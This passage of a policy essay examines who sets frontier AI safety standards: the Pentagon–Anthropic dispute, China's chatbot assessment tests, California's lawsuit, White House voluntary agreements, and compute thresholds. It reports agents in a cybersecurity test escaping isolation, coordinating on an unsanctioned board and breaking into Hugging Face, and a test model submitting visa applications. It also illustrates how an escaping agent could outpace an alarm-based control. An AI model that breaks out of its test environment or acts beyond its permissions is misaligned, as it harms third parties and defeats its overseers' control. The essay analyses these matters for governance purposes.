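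Officials objected to a company setting limits on how the military uses AI, rather than to the limits themselves. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had "no interest" in either use Anthropic banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that is right, Anthropic's limits would have had little effect on what the military did.

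The Pentagon had a point. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No military would want to phone a supplier for permission during an attack. Voters also can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't supply a vital tool and keep control over lawful uses of it.

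But "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is old or when the department's own lawyers interpret it in secret. The law can also change. If Congress loosened the rules on surveillance, every "all lawful uses" contract would allow more surveillance, whether or not the models had become safer. And a company that knows its product will fail at a task has useful information that no statute contains. It can reasonably say what the product can't do without claiming a veto over military operations.

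Different institutions should probably set the two limits. Anthropic is well placed to judge whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, since that is a technical question, though the Pentagon also tests models before using them. Congress should decide how closely a government may watch its own citizens, because that is a political question. Until it does, the limit will depend on either a company's terms of service or an official's reading of old statutes.

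### Did the threats change the limits?

Anthropic still held to both limits in May 2026, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In Dahl's terms, the government had close to zero power over that decision, because its threats did little to raise the chance that Anthropic would drop the limits.

The government had gained more through ordinary bargaining than through Hegseth's threats. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions before he made them, presumably because it wanted the contract.

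The military's terms for getting AI changed anyway, because it could buy from other companies. Axios reports that other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo in the court record, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Amodei was describing a rival that had just taken his customer, so this isn't good evidence of what the deal contained. But Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised such concerns suggests at least some of them agreed without being threatened.

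It is therefore hard to credit coercion with the result. If the Secretary had let the contract lapse and done nothing else, the military would still have moved to suppliers with fewer limits. The punishment added pressure on Anthropic's customers and partners. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model on work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

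Other companies may also have taken the punishment as a warning. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the punishment would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's similar argument that the D.C. ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Both claims come from interested parties, and they are hard to check because companies that stay silent leave no record. The effect is still plausible, because a firm that might have asked for a limit on surveillance now knows it could be punished for asking.

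The government also had to restrain itself because it wanted Anthropic's products and would lose them if it destroyed the company. In April, just after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, White House officials were discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

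### China writes the test

China's government can impose rules on AI companies without negotiating each contract. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Companies that only use a model internally don't have to register it. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the internet.

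A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out the details of the assessment. The "T" means it is recommended rather than compulsory. But a company must register before it can legally launch, and the standard describes a satisfactory assessment, so few companies would want to apply without following it. A European harmonised standard gets its force in a similar way, except that a European company usually assesses itself and then sells the product without waiting for official approval.

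The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the national image and spreading false information, along with violent and pornographic content.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial wrongs, such as copying protected work or revealing trade secrets.
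- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two apply to specialised services, such as medical ones, whose answers could be inaccurate or unreliable.

The provider builds sets of test questions covering these risks and checks the model's answers against fixed pass marks:

| Test | Size of question set | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
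| Does the model refuse what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The model must answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A chatbot could fail by refusing all questions about the government or by giving an unwelcome answer.

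The rules also cover training data. A company must sample each source before using it and exclude the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.

These are actual limits, which California's SB 53 and most international standards lack. An official can compare a model's score with a number the company didn't choose, but the company writes the questions. Suppose two providers each test a model on 300 questions that it should refuse. The first asks directly for a pamphlet calling for revolution, and its model refuses 290 times, or 97%. The second hides similar requests inside stories and jokes, and its model refuses 270 times, or 90%. The first model passes and the second fails, though the second may be safer. The regulator can reduce this problem by asking its own questions, and the Interim Measures let officials inspect a service and require the company to explain its training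 data and algorithms.

The list also shows that whoever chooses the risks decides which dangers the standard covers. None of the 31 risks is a model helping an amateur make a pathogen, so a developer could meet every pass mark without learning whether its model would fail the invented rule on pathogens. The standard's predecessor, a February 2024 technical document, told companies to watch for long-term dangers such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for them.

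It is hard to tell how far China's companies have shaped these rules. Technology firms commonly help draft Chinese standards, and they know what their models can do. A pass mark of 90% might be what the government demanded or the most that the firms said they could reach. Chinese companies rarely oppose the government in public, so we are unlikely to see one accept a rule that it openly fought. Even so, companies left to themselves would be unlikely to put subversion of the state at the top of a list of AI risks, and American companies haven't done so.

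### California sues after the harm

A government can also wait for something to go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an external evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

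On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claim yet.

The suit could cover some of what SB 53 leaves out. That law mainly punishes companies for breaking their own published rules, whereas a claim that safeguards were "inadequate" could lead a court to consider whether they were good enough, whatever the company had written. If the case gets that far, a judge or jury might have to decide how securely a developer must isolate its agents during a test. Other developers would then have reason to follow that decision. Following common practice might not protect them, as it didn't protect the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

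The suit also concerns a danger that release rules may not cover, because the agents did their damage during a test. A law requiring more tests before release, with no rules about how to isolate them, could have made such an accident more likely.

But lawsuits set standards slowly and unevenly. The parties may settle, and then nobody outside the case learns what the law required. A ruling might apply only to this accident, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about what it could have foreseen. A court can order compensation for a break-in but can do little to remedy a pandemic, so waiting for harm isn't acceptable for the worst dangers.

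### Which of the five choices did coercion settle?

| Choice | Pentagon | China | California's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Rejected two dangers as grounds for contract limits | Lists 31 risks | Agents escaping from a test |
| Measure | Set none for the two banned uses | Sets the tests; the company writes the questions | Open |
| Threshold | Whatever is lawful | 90%, 95% and 5% | A court may decide what is adequate |
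| Judge | The Pentagon, with limited review by courts | The company first, then the regulator | A court |
| Consequence | Exclusion from defence work | No registration, so no legal public launch | Open |

Coercion most clearly affected consequences. It also did a lot to settle who judges, although in China the company still runs the first test. Its effect on thresholds was mixed. China set numbers, while the Pentagon used a legal category, lawful use, in place of a company's judgement about what Claude could safely do. A lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do reliably. Neither American court had to decide how often an AI system may mistake a civilian for a soldier before it is unfit to choose targets.

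The choice of measure was the hardest to settle by force, because officials often lack the knowledge to produce a useful test. Hegseth didn't need a good test of autonomous targeting to win in Washington. He could exclude Anthropic in a week, but he couldn't have produced such a test that quickly.

China is the best evidence that state power matters most, since a different government would almost certainly choose a different list of dangers. The Pentagon case is weaker evidence. A company kept its limits despite an ultimatum from Secretary of War Hegseth, and the military got the terms it wanted from competitors. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, go without the best models, or try the Defense Production Act. The Act might have got him a contract without restrictions, but a model trained to refuse certain tasks could still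 have refused them.

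## Who decides under the White House's voluntary agreements?

The Pentagon punished one AI company for refusing its terms, but elsewhere the Trump administration has mostly asked frontier developers to cooperate. Between June and December 2026, it issued an order on testing new models, worked out an unpublished framework with the largest companies, signed an accord with six of them, and set up a task force to follow up on the accord. Formally, the companies can decline to take part in any of this. Some critics say this leaves the companies to regulate themselves, while others say the government has started licensing AI models without any law that allows it.

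### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Fortune (2026) reported that he had planned to sign an earlier version in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he disliked the text and cancelled the event. The signed order gives the government 30 days to review a new model, down from 90 in the earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributes the delay to pushback from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

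Most of the order is about protecting computer networks. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and the text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has four provisions that matter here:

- Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), must build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
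- The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.
- Developers may ask whether a model counts as covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They also help to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
- Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

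The 30 days end when the model is first released to partners, which may be well before the public launch. Suppose a company plans to give a model to several banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April. The government could start work on 30 January. If officials found something alarming on the last day, the order wouldn't let them stop the release.

The order's benchmark measures only the danger of hacking. The order wouldn't cover a model that helped amateurs make pathogens but was poor at breaking into computers, even if the model badly failed the hypothetical pathogen rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from the concerns of President Biden's 2023 order, such as aligning models with human values, to security against cyberattacks.

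It makes sense to keep a hacking benchmark secret, because developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold and the test questions might teach attackers something. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be a better check on the companies than on the Pentagon.

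The provision on licensing only stops officials from treating section 3 as authority for a licence. It doesn't limit their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part couldn't sue under it.

### The August framework

On 4 August officials presented the resulting framework at the White House to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people close to the talks.

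Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework applies to closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor the national security risk was clearly defined. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from across the administration will review it. By then a company has usually set a launch date and spent most of the money, so it has more to lose from any change the reviewers ask for.

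During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a secure environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees would have only limited use of it. This is stricter than anything in California's SB 53. Controls before release matter because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were evaluating an unreleased OpenAI model. However, the restriction would last at most 30 days and apply only to a developer that had volunteered.

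The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some people think this helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obligations. Smaller open-weight labs worry that customers will instead prefer closed models that look "government-approved". It is too early to tell who is right.

Omitting open-weight models is odd from a safety point of view, because a check before release is worth more for them than for closed models. A company that discovers a problem in a closed model can switch it off for everyone, but nobody can recall weights from thousands of private computers. The omission also excludes the models that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, though these companies were unlikely to volunteer for a review by American intelligence officials.

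### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "Super Intelligence" as his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The executives were Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Amazon and Microsoft, which both joined the 2023 White House pledge, did not sign.

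The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments at length. Each company promises to:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
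2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. set up an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

None of the four sets a limit on risk. The second and third concern whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company's control is an alarm that alerts staff within 24 hours if an AI agent leaves its test environment. The auditor runs ten drills, sees every alert arrive on time and reports that the control works. But an agent that needs only two hours to break into another company's network could do so before anyone knew. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have the same weakness, but a company that skips them will be breaking the law.

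The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". It also reports that Zuckerberg said company leaders had drafted the list of principles. If so, this is a very simple form of institutional power, in which the companies wrote the text and the president signed it. Zuckerberg had some reason to exaggerate the companies' part, but his account fits Trump's praise for their "self-policing" that day.

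The companies also had reasons to want an agreement. Their agents had been breaking into other firms' systems all summer, and midterm elections were five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. According to the same article, people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a fund aligned with the president, received in 2025. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Trump had long opposed regulating AI, so this doesn't show that the donations bought a mild agreement.

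Two lines in the accord could matter more than its four commitments. One is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). SB 53 began in much the same way. The other encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) calls an important concession that many people have overlooked. Only a couple of weeks earlier, Trump had suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely.

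### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority. Without that authority, it can't make rules that bind a company.

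The task force's main job is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, so the report is due by about 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: attacks on computer networks and critical infrastructure, misuse of biology and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and problems of "model control and accountability".

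The task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026). But after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They didn't explain what the consequences would be. Michael is now building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks to the government.

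On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates for parts of the accord. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, an article of 6 December, sets them out:

| What each company has said it will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Choose and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
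| Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are voluntary too. A company could hire an auditor a month before it has a standard to audit, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards", so each company apparently sets its own minimum.

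The companies' standards are also due about two weeks before the task force's report. If both arrive on time, six sets of company standards will already exist when officials decide what the government should require. Officials could ignore them, but it would be much easier to start from them, as the drafters of SB 53 did.

### Who makes the five choices here?

The June order and the September accord divide the choices very differently:

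| Choice | Order and August framework | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The president chose hacking; the framework reportedly covers "national security" risks | Executives and the president named hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems |
| Measure | Security agencies, in secret | Each company |
| Threshold | Security agencies, in secret | Each company |
| Judge | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; a group of officials reviews them | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board |
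| Consequence | Up to 30 days of government access, with no stated power to block a release | The company fixes the problem |

The task force makes none of the five choices yet. It can ask for dates and recommend laws, and its report might change the list of dangers.

If the head of a civilian agency replaced the NSA's director, the threshold might become public and perhaps change. The benchmark would still measure hacking, because the president chose that. The accord would probably change much more if customers replaced the six companies. A hospital that buys AI models would presumably want a common minimum score and a chance to read the audit, but the companies don't need either for their own purposes.

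The last change of president is better evidence than either guess. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the emphasis of federal policy moved from safety to security. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. Trump had opposed government review of AI models, yet he created one 17 months after returning to office. The models' growing skill at hacking would probably have pushed almost any president towards some kind of check, without determining who ran it or which other dangers it covered.

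### Could AI companies regulate themselves as stockbrokers do?

The invitation to set standards together could lead to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under government supervision. Vinh Nguyen, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and was formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects Clayton to give the six companies tacit approval to create one. The obvious model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Clayton knows it well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it.

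FINRA has thousands of members and a board that includes directors who represent the public, so a few large firms would struggle to take it over. By law, a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join, FINRA can fine or expel it, and the Commission must approve most new rules. A body founded on the accord would start with six members, any of which could leave.

Nguyen thinks that nobody will trust the six if they alone define safety and judge themselves. He expects that, left to themselves, they would measure whether AI can develop itself, how much it knows about hacking, biology and chemistry, and whether people can control it. National security officials might care more about whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups about whether it leaks personal information. He therefore proposes several conditions:

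- A national laboratory, such as Sandia, or a similar research centre would help to decide what to measure, so that security agencies have a say.
- Civil society groups would nominate an organisation to present the harms that they consider worst, such as those to children.
- Banks and health-care firms that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups would join as a second class of member and advise on standards. If the companies rejected their advice, they could complain publicly or go to a government overseer.
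- Allied bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would have a forum for comments.
- The organisation and the task force would agree on how companies report serious incidents.

These conditions would bring in people who had no part in the accord, but mostly as advisers. Europe's consumer and worker organisations are in a similar position on JTC 21, where they can speak but not vote. The European Commission's power to refuse the result also mattered a great deal in the dispute there over ISO/IEC 42001. Nguyen's overseer would have a weaker role, making the process clear and transparent. He leaves the task force to consider whether the government needs new legal powers over the organisation, and without them it would be hard to call the arrangement a FINRA for AI.

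### Too weak, or too strong?

The two main complaints about these agreements seem contradictory because they concern different documents. Companies hold nearly all the discretion under the accord, and Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it puts too much faith in self-policing. Security officials hold most of the discretion under the August framework, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime".

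The licensing complaint comes from the right as well. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, used almost the same words when he told Nolan that the White House was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The order's text contradicts these critics, since a developer can legally ignore the whole process, but the administration's treatment of companies outside it supports them. The administration had just tried to blacklist Anthropic, and the Congressional Research Service mentions that it had also required the company to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that saw this might "volunteer" a model without anyone making a threat. The power would then be partly compulsory, even though the procedure is optional.

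This is plausible but hard to prove, since outsiders can't tell whether a company complies willingly or out of fear. The best test would be a large developer skipping the review. If it kept its contracts and released its model without trouble, the critics would have to reconsider.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, says, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The Center for American Progress warns that Trump could use the process against his enemies. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin could compare the official reasons with emails and memos that came out in court. If the threshold were classified and the framework unpublished, it would be much harder to show that officials had delayed a model out of spite.

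Secret rules may also entrench the largest firms. A company at the 4 August meeting could ask what "state-of-the-art" meant and plan its next launch accordingly, while a smaller one had to rely on press reports.

Defenders of the accord argue that self-regulation suits a fast-changing technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, another professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

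There is a fairly strong case that voluntary agreements are faster. The August framework took two months, whereas Europe's standards bodies took more than three years to adopt their first standard for the AI Act. Part of the reason is that the American documents leave more undecided, and it is quicker to agree to have "robust" controls when nobody has to define "robust".

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued for flexibility, saying that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A detailed law might have become outdated just as quickly. But a promise that a company can easily update is also easy to weaken, as several companies did with their own safety frameworks.

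Trump said that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is true of most legislators but less true of the NSA, which knows more about hacking than most AI companies do. Even OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists government resources that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. So the need for expertise is a reason to involve the companies, but not to let them set the thresholds alone.

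### The alternatives in Congress

Neither the order nor the accord cancels any state law. The companies that signed in September still have to comply with SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, where those laws apply to them. Overriding state laws, known as pre-emption, would take an act of Congress. Earlier attempts have failed, and OpenAI's plan to combine pre-emption with federal testing is still a proposal.

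Two other proposals would give Congress more say over frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing, and was still a discussion draft in July. Trahan also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian-led body in charge of oversight. Of the five choices, this bill would most directly change who judges frontier models. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

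Neither is likely in the short term. Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse on AI at the end of September and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, only weeks before the six companies are due to finish their own minimum standards.

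## What does control of computing power decide?

Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, Google, Meta and xAI own large data centres, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, and Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which own more compute than most of the signatories, didn't sign. So you can't infer much about a company's view of safety standards from the number of chips it owns. Compute could still shape those standards by determining who can build a frontier model, which developers a law covers and who can cut off a developer's supply.

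### From chip design to rented server

Several companies handle an AI chip before a developer can use it. Nvidia, or a cloud company such as Google, designs the chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Memory makers, mostly South Korean, supply the fast memory that sits beside the chip. Other firms assemble the servers, and a data-centre operator provides the building, cooling and electricity. A developer that can't afford all this rents time on the servers from a cloud provider.

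The AI chip supply chain depends on only a few suppliers at several stages. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Even a large country finds it hard to build its own supply chain. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. A government that controls one stage of the supply chain can therefore put pressure on data centres it doesn't own.

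### Who owns the world's AI compute?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned AI chips with the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts their share at about 11% when measured by electric power instead of calculations, presumably because Chinese chips do fewer calculations per watt.

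The leading developers use much less than the world's total computing power, and two of them own very little of what they use. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the information on owners comes from its *AI Chip Owners* page.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
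| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | Itself |

These are middle estimates with wide margins. Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or around 30% of the world's AI compute. Companies use much of the rest to serve other cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

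*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three ways to assign computing power to a country: by the data centre's location, by its owner's home country, and by the chip vendor's home country. A Microsoft data centre outside Paris that is full of Nvidia chips is French by the first measure and American by the other two.

They applied these questions to nine large cloud providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries had data-centre clusters with AI chips, and only 24 had chips suitable for training. The EU had 27 of the 132 clusters, one more than the United States. These counts don't reflect the clusters' size. Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025.

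*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, US companies' share of investment was 56%. The data stop in 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, so the real shares could be quite different.

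### Compute buys experience

A developer can write a safety framework from experience only if it has trained a model dangerous enough to learn from. That experience is getting more expensive. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. In 2025, about half of it went to research and training, and the rest went to serving customers. In 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer would therefore have to pay for far more than one successful run.

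Control of computing power gives the leading developers an advantage before any committee meets. They see how a new model fails months before outsiders do, so officials ask them about it. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, so regulators elsewhere will mostly be writing rules for foreign companies' models.

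A large supply of compute isn't enough to build a leading AI lab. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are all among the world's largest owners of compute, but Epoch AI thinks Google's and Meta's labs are much more advanced than those inside Microsoft and Amazon. It also describes the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive despite having fewer resources.

### Who does a compute threshold cover?

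Legislators also use compute to decide which developers must follow a standard. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then meet the safety duties set out in the Code of Practice. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and both thresholds still apply.

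A developer can estimate its position before training starts:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active at any one time, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 is roughly how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

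Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

This is above the EU's line and well below California's. The company would have to assess the model's serious risks for the European Commission, but if this was its largest model, it wouldn't need a safety framework under SB 53. With the same number of parameters, the model would reach California's line of 10²⁶ operations at about 83 trillion training tokens, and it would stay under the EU's line if the company stopped at 8 trillion.

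Such a run is expensive but feasible. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-organised run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish in about 52 days. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost around $25 million, excluding staff, failed runs and experiments. OpenAI could do it with less than 1% of the compute it had at the end of 2025.

These thresholds spare small developers, but legislators care about what a model can do, and the number of computing operations is becoming a less reliable proxy for that.

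One reason is that training a model of a given ability takes less compute over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's line, yet V3 competed with the best American models of its time. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model as capable as the 1.8 × 10²⁵ one will fall below the EU's line within a year.

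The other reason is that a finished model can use more compute on each question. Hawkins and colleagues note that this is partly how models such as OpenAI's o3 improved at reasoning. Running our example model takes about 2N operations per token, or 4 × 10¹¹. If an attacker lets it write a million tokens of reasoning about how to break into a network, instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much compute. It may then find a way in that the shorter attempt missed, but its legal status stays the same because its training compute hasn't changed.

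The laws provide some ways to correct their computing thresholds. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can contest its classification, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list or change the threshold without a new act of Parliament. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update its definitions. These safeguards depend on officials knowing which small models are dangerous, a judgment the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

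A threshold also differs from the other effects of compute because the owners of the chips don't choose it. The EU and California set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten for the same industry, and neither depends on who owns the chips.

### Export controls

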